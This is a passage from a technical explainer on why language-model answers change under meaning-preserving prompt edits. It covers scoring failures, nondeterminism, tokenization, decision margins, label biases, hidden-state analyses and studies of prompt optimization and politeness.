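Scoring rules could explain part of the harm from padding, however. Romanou and colleagues told models to put their choice inside an answer tag, and their program read only the text inside it. When the prompt included worked examples and was wrapped in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing on most of these benchmarks. A model that merely failed to follow the question should still score about as well as guessing, so Llama probably often left out the tag or filled it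 incorrectly.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Repeated runs of the same prompt can give different outputs, most obviously because the model samples its output at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the output often still varies because rounding errors can differ between runs.

A model's token scores are sums of many terms, and the hardware rounds the intermediate results. If it kept three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would give 1000, because 1004 rounds down each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would give 1010. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the type and number of processors and with how many requests a server handles together.

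*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines, identifies changing server load as the main reason why commercial services give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Engineers at the company sent a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of additions in the model's calculations independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower.

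Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token differs, every later token may differ too, so long chains of reasoning are especially likely to diverge.

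Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and measured how accuracy varied. The accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and 1.0 point on the larger MATH500. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of this variation.

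Current models still vary between runs, usually by less. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, includes three repeats of every combination of model and test condition, 18 combinations in all. The pooled standard deviation σ was 0.70 points. Two single runs then have to differ by about

1.96 × σ × √2 ≈ 1.9 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the paper describes all smaller differences as flat. The noise ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another, so a threshold from one model may not suit a different one.

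Some of the movement in the earlier experiments may come from variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and assumed that this variation was close to zero, which is doubtful because they let the models reason at length before answering. Hua and colleagues also used greedy decoding without repeats, so some of the 27% of questions that switched might also have switched between runs of a single template.

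### Subtracting the variation between runs

The control is to run the identical prompt several times, measure how much the results vary, and subtract that from the variation between prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give the exact formula. For N prompts, each run M times on one question, let pₙ be the probability of a correct answer under prompt n. The variance of the N measured scores is then, on average,

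variance of the pₙ + (N − 1)/N × mean of pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M

The variance of the pₙ is the real prompt effect. The other term is random variation, which shrinks as M grows.

Suppose the shop runs Templates A and B ten times each on one ambiguous review, and the model is right eight times with A and six times with B. The two scores, 0.8 and 0.6, have a variance of 0.01. The random term is ½ × (0.016 + 0.024)/2, which is also 0.01, so none of the variance is left to attribute to the prompt. The 20-point gap is no larger than chance would be expected to produce with ten runs per template. If the model were right 80 and 60 times out of 100, the random term would be only 0.001, and nearly all of the variance would be due to the prompt.

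Gao and colleagues applied this to 16 system prompts, with 128 responses per prompt to each question, using a small Qwen3 model. On AIME 2024 questions, the variation between responses was larger than the variation between prompts. On instruction-following tasks with strict output rules, the prompts mattered much more. A language model had written these prompts to try to improve the score, so they differed more than edits that kept the meaning the same would. The prompt effect also shrank as Gao and colleagues averaged over more questions, because different prompts worked best on different questions.

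Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, tested a much smaller edit. They asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt at temperature zero. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" moved accuracy on single questions by up to 60 points, in both directions, but the differences again balanced out over the whole set. The shifts on single questions are real prompt effects. Chance could produce a gap of roughly 20 points on the most extreme of a few hundred questions, but not one of 60, and a scoring failure is unlikely because both prompts asked for the answer in the same form.

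*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares whole replies to exact repeats and to edited inputs, at temperature zero. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 with exact repeats and 0.57 with edits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 0.09 and 0.27. These figures measure differences in wording, many of which would leave the answer unchanged.

An effect larger than the noise between runs may still have little to do with the particular edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effects of targeted changes to medical prompts, such as more uncertain or more colourful language, with the variation between repeated runs and the effect of ordinary paraphrasing. Fourteen effects exceeded the variation between runs, but 12 of them were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Someone who had only rerun the original prompt would have credited the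 tone with changes that ordinary paraphrasing could also cause.

Repeated runs need no new labels and can make a comparison much more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that variation between runs was typically larger than variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces only the variation between runs. A developer who reruns the same 50 reviews a hundred times will know precisely how the templates do on those reviews, but will still be uncertain about how they do on others.

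### Finding the cause of a difference

Suppose Template B scores lower than Template A on the shop's labelled reviews. Four steps can separate the possible causes.

1. Save every reply and record how each verdict came about. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tries six text patterns on each multiple-choice reply and sends the ones that match none to an LLM judge. If the judge can't tell which option the model chose, the reply drops out of the total instead of counting as wrong. Leaving out replies can flatter a model that mostly fails on hard questions, so the number left out belongs next to the score.

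2. Read the replies to the reviews on which the two templates received different verdicts, and score both sets again with a judge or a better parser. If the gap disappears, it was a scoring failure.

3. Run each template several times on the same reviews with the same settings, alternating between them so that changes in server load affect both. Then compare how often A and B disagree with how often each disagrees with its own repeats. For a task with two possible answers, and with p for the probability that the model answers "positive", the expected difference is

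   disagreement between A and B − average disagreement between repeats = mean of (p under A − p under B)²

If repeated runs of either template disagree on 4% of reviews, and templates A and B disagree with each other on 10%, the remaining 6% is an estimate of the prompt effect. This estimate is the average, across reviews, of the squared difference between the two templates' probabilities of giving a particular label. No squared difference can exceed 1, so the change of template must have affected at least about 6% of the reviews. If A and B disagree no more often than repeated runs do, random variation is enough to explain their disagreement.

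4. Try a few other rewordings of Template A. If they change as many answers as Template B does, the model is sensitive to rewording in general on these reviews, and the capitals and double colons in Template B deserve no special blame.

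## Why an edit that keeps the meaning can change the answer

Some answers still change after an evaluator has ruled out scoring failures and random variation. A person reads Templates A and B as the same request, but they contain different tokens. The different tokens change the model's internal values, which determine how probable each answer is. Experiments have demonstrated parts of this chain, while the evidence for other parts is correlational.

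### A different sequence of tokens

A space can change the tokens, just as a capital letter can. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the letter "D" is token 35, while "D" with a space in front of it is token 423.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures how much tokenization matters when a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option letters. The evaluator can treat the space before the letter as a separate token in the prompt and look up "D", or as part of the answer token and look up " D". The text is the same either way. On MMLU, all 15 models scored higher with the space inside the answer token, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of the differences were statistically significant. The choice also changed the top-scoring model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly the same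 both ways, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. This is good evidence that the tokens caused the difference. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the effect on accuracy was no longer significant.

A prompt that stops partway through a token can harm the model's predictions much more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama model the text " natural language processin" and found that it assigned the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. Because " processing" was always a single token in the training text, the model never saw the tokens " process" and "in" followed by "g", and learned that some other letter must come next.

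A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem. Word tokens usually include the preceding space, so a negative label after "Sentiment:" is normally the single token " negative". If the developer has already typed the space, the model has to continue with "negative" without one, which was rare in its training data. Biderman and colleagues describe a widely used evaluation program that avoids this by moving trailing spaces from the prompt into the answer.

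English prompts that end with a complete word and no space generally end where a token ends. But in code and Chinese, a single token often spans a natural boundary, such as the one between the closing bracket and colon in Python's "def main():". Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a text and supplied its first part, ending at a natural boundary inside a token. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the supplied part ended where a token ended, and larger models did no better.

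Token changes in the middle of a prompt usually do less harm than changes at the end. A typo can break up a familiar word, as when GPT-2's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro" (*TokSuite*, 2025), but models can often read unusual splits. In *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025), instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance across 20 benchmarks when unchanged text was split into tokens at random. That figure is for English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies widely with the language, model and task. Tokenization has therefore been shown to cause sensitivity to edits at the end of a prompt, but it only partly explains sensitivity to edits elsewhere.

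### The margin between the top two answers

Whether a change in the tokens affects the answer depends on how close the decision was. For the shop's reviews, define the gap as

gap = log P(negative) − log P(positive)

The model answers "negative" when the gap is above zero and "positive" when it is below. The size of the gap is the margin. An edit flips the answer if it moves the gap towards zero by more than the margin.

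Suppose switching from Template A to Template B moves the gap by 0.5 towards "positive" for every review. The table shows the effect on two reviews, counting only the two permitted answers.

| Review | Gap under A | P(negative) under A | Gap under B | P(negative) under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery died after two days." | 2.94 | 95% | 2.44 | 92% |
| "Does the job, but I expected more." | 0.20 | 55% | −0.30 | 43% |

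The model still classifies the first review as negative, but its answer for the second changes. Changing its answer for the first would take a shift almost six times as large.

If a model picks the more probable of two options, an edit changes its answer when it shifts the probabilities enough to reverse their order. This follows from arithmetic, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the inputs whose answers change in practice are mostly those with small margins, where the two probabilities are close. If edits shifted the probabilities much more for some inputs than for others, the margin would be a poor guide to which answers change.

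In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on French questions with apostrophes or accents removed, or typos added. Changes from a correct to an incorrect answer were concentrated among questions where the correct answer had originally led by the smallest margin. In one example, Qwen3-14B had to divide 30,000 by 10 twice. It still chose the correct answer, 300, with a few accents missing, but chose a different option when one more was removed. The probability of the correct answer had started to change before the model's choice did.

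The heavier edits lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Within each model family, larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities did not always worsen by less. One possible explanation is that the edits still shift a larger model's probabilities, but more of its answers stay the same because its top answer leads the others by a wider margin.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) also found that uncertainty predicted flips, in a model that answers questions about medical images. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it is high when the margin is small. When an input that flipped under paraphrasing was paired with one that didn't, the one that flipped had higher entropy about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of the inputs cut the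 flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. The model had already been trained to be more stable, so the figures may differ for a model without that training.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, offer less direct support. Small changes to an input altered the answer more often when the model sampled from its most probable tokens than when it used greedy decoding. They infer that the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible labels for sensitive inputs. This evidence is weaker because sampling can change the answer even when the input stays the same.

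### Preferences that don't depend on the question

One reason a template can push the gap towards "positive" is that models favour some answers regardless of the input, and the format affects how strongly they do so.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described several of these biases in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). The model favoured the label that appeared most often among the worked examples, the label of the last few examples, and words that are common in ordinary text. Later work found that models answering multiple-choice questions also favour certain option letters and positions, for which *Mind the Gap* cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) and Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2024).

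Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring the bias with a content-free input. The shop would put "N/A" in the place of the review. An unbiased template should give "positive" and "negative" equal probabilities, since there is no review to judge. Suppose Template B gives "positive" 62% and "negative" 38%. The correction, called contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescales the results so they add up to one:

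corrected P(y) ∝ P(y | review) / P(y | "N/A")

For the borderline review in the table, Template B gives "negative" a probability of 0.43 and "positive" 0.57. Dividing these by 0.38 and 0.62 respectively gives 1.13 and 0.92. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives "negative" a probability of 0.55, the same as under Template A.

The correction needs no labels, but it does need the model's probabilities. It adds the same amount to the gap for every review, so it works perfectly here only because the example assumes that the template shifts every review equally. Meincke and colleagues found that real edits can also push different inputs in opposite directions, and a constant correction can't remove such shifts. In its review of earlier work, *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration as a partial remedy for the shifts of up to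 30 points that Zhao and colleagues found.

The order of the worked examples matters too. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) that reordering the same examples could change accuracy a lot, and that the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another. A bias towards recent labels would explain some of this. If the last three reviews in a few-shot prompt are all positive, the model is more likely to answer "positive". According to Su and colleagues, Bertsch and colleagues found in 2024 that order mattered much less when the prompt contained hundreds of examples.

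A bias towards one option letter can change many answers and have little effect on average accuracy. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A to D, the questions where a preference for A helps can offset those where it hurts. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU with the options in their original order and 61.5% on average when they were permuted. But listing the options before the question lowered accuracy to 44.5%. A likely reason is that each token's internal values depend only on the tokens before it, so the model had to process the options before the question.

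The wording of an answer option can also make a model more likely to choose it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaces each option with several paraphrases and scores the option by the most probable one. One of the models tested gave a higher score to "The mountain was submerged" than to the original, "The mountain was covered by water". Shorter options tend to score higher, but that doesn't explain every changed answer. In about a quarter of the English cases where a correct answer became wrong, the winning wrong option was at least as long as the best version of the correct one.

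Experiments have shown that these preferences exist and that prompts can change their strength. It is less clear how much of current models' sensitivity they explain, because most of the direct evidence comes from older or smaller models.

### What changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can compare hidden states between two prompt formats.

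Sclar and colleagues collected the final hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B for 1,000 inputs in each of 10 formats per task. Each state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers reduced these to principal components, the combinations that vary most across the prompts, and trained a classifier to identify the format from those components. With 100 components, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks. The state that the model uses to produce its first token therefore still contains information about the format.

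That result doesn't show that the format affects the answer, because the model might encode the format without using it. Sclar and colleagues also checked whether tasks with easily separated formats had a larger spread in accuracy. With 100 components, separability was near its maximum for almost every task, so they used only the top two. The correlation between separability and spread was 0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five. At 0.42, separability accounts for about 18% of the variation in spread between tasks. The link is moderate, and no intervention tested whether it is causal.

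Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up an entry in a list and changed only the character between the worked examples. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on that character. The attention score of the correct entry, a measure of its influence on the output, was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. It seems plausible that the line breaks helped the model find the right entry, but the researchers didn't change attention directly to see whether accuracy would change too.

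*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* breaks the model's output down into the effects of combinations of words. The output is v, the log-odds of the correct answer. To find the joint effect of "not" and "bad" in a review, the method hides all the other words and computes

effect = v(not, bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(neither)

If the four values are 1.2, −0.1, −1.0 and 0, the joint effect is 2.3. Together the words point strongly to "positive", although neither does alone. The effects of all combinations, plus the value with every word hidden, add up to exactly the model's log-odds for the full text.

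One question in the study asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the dataset, when an edit changed the answer, about half of the important effects reversed their sign. Most of the important effects were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. In those cases, the changes must have largely cancelled out or been too small in total to overcome the margin between answers.

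The sum would match the output of any function, so the match doesn't prove that the model computes its answer from these combinations. It does show that how the model responds to the words can change a lot even when its answer stays the same. The instability was lower in larger models, in those with supervised fine-tuning, and when the prompt included worked examples.

Differences can also grow from layer to layer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names or number formats in 677 school mathematics problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and ran them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer's hidden states to show what the model would predict at that layer. When the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the predictions for the two versions first diverged about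 two layers earlier than in the other cases. In Mistral-7B, the difference between the two versions at layer 4 was 1.7 times as large for these problems as for stable ones, and at the last layer it was 9.9 times as large.

Han and colleagues then tested for causation by copying hidden states from the run on the original problem into the run on the edited one. Copying them at a single layer restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 flipped problems for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B.

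### The Taylor-expansion account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain all this with one formula. They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a smooth function that takes a hidden state and returns the log-probability of an answer y. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function near h₀ with a straight line:

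log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g tells how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the two states.

If a hidden state has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), and an edit moves the state by (2, 1), the predicted change is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, and the upper limit is 0.32 × 2.24 = 0.71. If the edit moves the state by (1, 3) instead, the predicted change is zero, although the limit rises to 1.0. The answer's probability may therefore not change even when the limit is high.

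On this account, a model should be stable if it brings prompts with the same meaning close together. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier does something similar with pictures of the same class in most of its layers, but that language models move equivalent prompts apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose.

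They tested the account on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, punctuation or capitals, and then paraphrases. The paper contradicts itself on whether replacing a word with a synonym moves the states more than shifting the position of the tokens does. The larger shifts from typos than from paraphrases fit the finding by Romanou and colleagues that typos lowered scores more.

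Liu and Chu also overwrote the hidden state of one prompt with that of the other, partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, the two prompts' log-probabilities for the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average without the intervention. The difference fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway, and 0.73 three-quarters of the way. This shows that the edit affects the answer through the difference in hidden states. But copying one prompt's state into the other should bring the outputs closer under almost any theory, so this result does little to test the straight-line approximation.

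The first-order approximation is the weakest part of the account. It is reliable only over short distances, and 70 may be far too long. The limit also applies only to the approximation, so the true change can exceed it where the function curves. Part of the growth in distance may come from larger numbers in later layers. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's states to the same length before comparing them, which caps the distance at 2. The distances in the language models therefore can't have been scaled that way.

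The formula also tracks the probability of only one answer, but a flip depends on the gap between two answers. An edit that lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 0.5 changes nothing if it lowers the runner-up's by the same amount. The same caution applies to their finding that the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did, because a template that raises every option's score equally doesn't change which one wins. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych did find, using a gradient-based measure, that tokens in the fixed text influenced the output more on average than tokens in the input.

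The Taylor-expansion account is a useful description of how distance and steepness combine, and some evidence from small models supports it. The claim that it predicts answer flips in current large models is still a conjecture.

### Which inputs flip, and in which direction

These accounts give a developer some idea of where to expect changes. Inputs with small margins are the most likely to flip, and typos or a cut-off token at the end of the prompt are riskier than a polite rewording. Predictions for individual inputs are still far from certain. The best measure in *Fragile Reasoning* used how steadily the difference grew from layer to layer, and it ranked a flipped problem above a stable one only 68% of the time.

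None of the accounts predicts whether a flip will correct an error or introduce one. Suppose that Template A's probabilities are well calibrated, so that 55% of the reviews given a 55% probability of being negative really are negative. If Template B flips the answers to 100 such reviews, 55 correct answers become wrong and 45 wrong answers become correct, a net loss of only 10 correct answers even though all 100 changed.

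Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but it changed the verdict on up to 23% of questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's most frequent verdict across the paraphrases differed from its original one on 16.5% of questions, but accuracy rose by only half a point.

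Some studies make edits look more harmful than they are by counting only the answers that change from right to wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* reports that 29% to 45% of problems flipped in this direction. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* examines both directions. Some of the answers that became wrong had been right only because the correct option was better phrased than the others, and some that became right had been wrong because the correct option was worded unnaturally. In both cases, one option's probability overtakes another's, so telling them apart requires knowing the correct answer.

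## Why the best prompt cannot be picked by reading it

A developer without labelled data can identify some bad prompts by reading them. But reading is a poor way to rank sensible prompts, because the effect of a wording choice depends on the rest of the prompt, the model and sometimes the scoring method.

### An irregular landscape of formats

Sclar and colleagues found little evidence that similar prompt formats have similar accuracies, so a developer can't rely on an untried template's resemblance to a known one to judge how well it will work. They tested chains of three formats, each differing from the one before by a single edit. They scored 300 chains on each of 24 tasks and counted how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both. This happened in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Chance alone would give about a third, since two of the six possible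 orders of three numbers steadily rise or fall.

If every edit had a fixed effect, so that a double colon always lowered accuracy by two points, then two edits to different parts of the format would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time. The observed rate was a third, which suggests that an edit's effect depends on the rest of the format. Measurement error probably contributes too, because each accuracy was measured on only 250 inputs, so formats with nearly equal accuracy would be ranked in a random order.

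Sclar and colleagues also looked for individual formatting features that predict accuracy. They scored 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, grouped the formats by one feature at a time, and checked whether any two groups had clearly separate ranges of accuracy. They found such groups for the separator after the field name on 22% of tasks, for the numbering style on 10%, for the string between fields on 1%, and for capital letters on none. Capitals can still matter within a particular format, as in the earlier example with lower-case field names, but a developer can't count on the same gain in another format.

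The better format can depend on how the evaluator scores the answers. On a stereotype classification task, field names without colons scored 82.6% and field names with colons scored 4.3% under option-probability scoring. Under exact matching, the version with colons scored higher, at 61.2% to 33.2%. The chain test used exact matching, so some of its irregularity may come from replies that contained no valid option. Formats that produced more valid replies tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and 0.93 to 0.96 for the Falcon models.

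Changes to the content of an instruction seem to have more regular effects. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) collected the prompts that several search methods had written for DeepSeek-V3.1 and turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far apart two prompts could be before the accuracy of one no longer helped predict the accuracy of the other. This distance was about four times as large on a task that involves labelling items in financial text as on two others, one about financial formulas and one about operating apps. A rule that clears up one confusion between financial labels may well help with related labels, which would explain the larger distance.

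Even when similar prompts perform similarly, that helps predict a prompt's performance only after someone has scored a prompt like it. The best prompts may also be hard to tell apart. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, a setting small enough to try every prompt up to a given length. Many prompts close to the best one did almost equally well, so a wrong choice among them makes little difference to performance.

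### The Star Trek prompt

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) gives an extreme example of a prompt that few people would choose by reading. Battle and Gollapudi set out to measure whether encouragement helps a model solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their system messages combined one of five openers (such as "You are an expert mathematician."), one of three task descriptions and one of four closers (such as "This will be fun!"). Each list included a blank option, and there were 60 combinations in total. They tested all 60 on Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, with and without step-by-step reasoning, using the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions of the test set.

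The phrases made almost no difference without step-by-step reasoning, and with it their effect varied by model. On 100 questions, Mistral-7B scored 35% with no system message and 35% to 44% with the various phrases, so encouragement never lowered its score. Llama2-13B scored 47% with no message and 45% on average across the 60 combinations. Battle and Gollapudi looked for a pattern across models and concluded that there may be no real trend.

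They then tried a prompt optimizer, a program that writes new candidate prompts, scores them and keeps the best. Each model wrote prompts for itself, using a separate set of questions. For Llama2-70B, the best prompt on 50 questions had a system message that began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence" and made the model start its answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi wrote that they would have expected such prompts to do badly.

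The scores don't show that this prompt was the best one. The table gives the results for Llama2-70B with step-by-step reasoning.

| System message | 50 questions given to the optimizer | 50 evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Star Trek prompt | 66% (used to write it) | 52% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 44% | 68% (used to pick it) |
| No system message | not reported | 60% |
| Range of all 60 combinations | not reported | 56% to 68% |

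Each of the two prompts did well on the questions used to select it and worse on the others. On the 50 evaluation questions, which the optimizer never saw, the Star Trek prompt scored 52%, below all 60 hand-written combinations, including the one with no message. That isn't strong evidence against it either, because with 50 questions each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the lowest hand-written score was only two questions higher.

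Battle and Gollapudi's experiment shows that a very odd prompt can compete with ordinary ones, so oddness alone is a poor reason to reject a candidate. It is weaker evidence for their claim that optimized prompts generalize better. They argue this because the optimized prompts' scores usually differed less between the two sets of questions, but the optimizer's questions were probably harder. With 100 questions in each set, the best hand-written prompt for Llama2-70B scored 70% on the evaluation questions and 39% on the optimizer's. All 60 combinations scored between 62% and 70% on the evaluation questions, so choosing the luckiest of them can explain only a few points of that gap. An optimized prompt could have similar scores on both sets because it suited the harder questions it had been tuned on.

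### Prompts that suit one model and not another

Prompt rankings are only slightly similar from one model to another. A prompt's text is the same for every model, so the text alone can't show which prompt will work best on a given model. When Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of prompt formats, the format that did better on one LLaMA-2 model also did better on another only a little more often than chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format did better in only 61% of pairs.

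*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for natural paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of user requests, and people checked and corrected them. Seven models answered every version, and GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer against its own answer. For each request, the researchers then ranked the versions separately for each model by how well it did. Agreement among the seven rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.238, where 1 means identical rankings. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.11 between any two models. Almost no version was the worst for all seven. Some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs, which nobody could predict from the text.

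Newer models also differ in which prompt changes help them. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models chess positions with lists of legal moves and a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. They then used six optimizers to revise the prompt for each model. One optimizer, which only adds solved examples, raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.7% to 23.2%. No optimizer improved Luna's average score over the one-sentence instruction.

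The appearance of the winning prompts did not predict their gains either. The prompts with the largest gain, 7.6 points for Flash Lite, averaged 930 characters, more than three-quarters of which were worked examples. Another optimizer produced prompts two to four times as long and full of chess advice, but these gained less on the models where they won.

When Lesort and colleagues moved the selected prompts between models, 31 of the 49 transfers raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt from Flash Lite lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models in the test with 7% of the puzzles solved, raised it on all seven others. With that prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6%, above the 16.3% from the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself. Many of the other changes were small enough to be noise. Still, a developer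 would have been unlikely to guess that a prompt from such a weak model would transfer well.

Prompts sometimes carry general guidance that helps other models too. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain, across four kinds of programming task, of 3.5 points from a prompt distilled from a model's own reasoning and 1.3 points from another model's prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), however, optimized system prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average when moved to a different model. These prompts differ in content as well as wording, so the results are better evidence about borrowing a prompt than about rewording one without changing its meaning.

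### Asking the model to choose

In tests by Cao and colleagues, models did little better than chance at predicting which wording of a request would work better for them. The researchers showed Llama-2 models and ChatGPT pairs of paraphrases, in both orders, and asked which would lead to the more helpful and accurate reply. The models picked the version that worked better for them 50% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the pair consisted of the best and worst versions, the highest success rate was 59%, for Llama-2-70B, and ChatGPT's was 51%.

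The researchers also tried to predict prompt quality from signals inside the models. One was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Gonen and colleagues had earlier found that prompts with lower perplexity tend to work better. In this study, about 45% of requests showed little or no correlation between perplexity and quality for the Llama models, and among all the requests, the correlation was positive about as often as negative. A small network trained to rank paraphrases from the model's hidden states was right little more than half the time.

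Letting the models rewrite the requests was worse than leaving the requests unchanged. Llama-2-13B's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 24.0% to 10.8% when it answered requests it had rewritten. These models all date from early 2024 or before, and current ones write much better prompts. But in the chess experiment, the results still ranged from clear gains to losses when Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the instructions for four of the six optimizers. Gemini 3.5 Flash had solved more puzzles than any of the eight target models.

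### Politeness, tips and personas

Much popular advice about prompting recommends a phrase that should help with any question. Politeness is a good test of such advice because adding "please" doesn't change the task. Meincke and colleagues found that polite prompts did better on some questions and commanding prompts on others, with about equal performance overall. They conclude that it is hard to know in advance whether an approach will help with a particular question.

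Studies that average over questions disagree on whether polite or rude prompts score higher. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o, which scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones, a gap equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports the opposite tendency in GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in five. In one comparison, though, very polite prompts scored 2.15 points below neutral ones.

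Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 prompts and replies in three languages. Polite prompts improved the average quality of replies by up to 11%, but the effect varied by language and model. Quality was judged on traits such as clarity and depth, so it could improve even if accuracy stayed the same.

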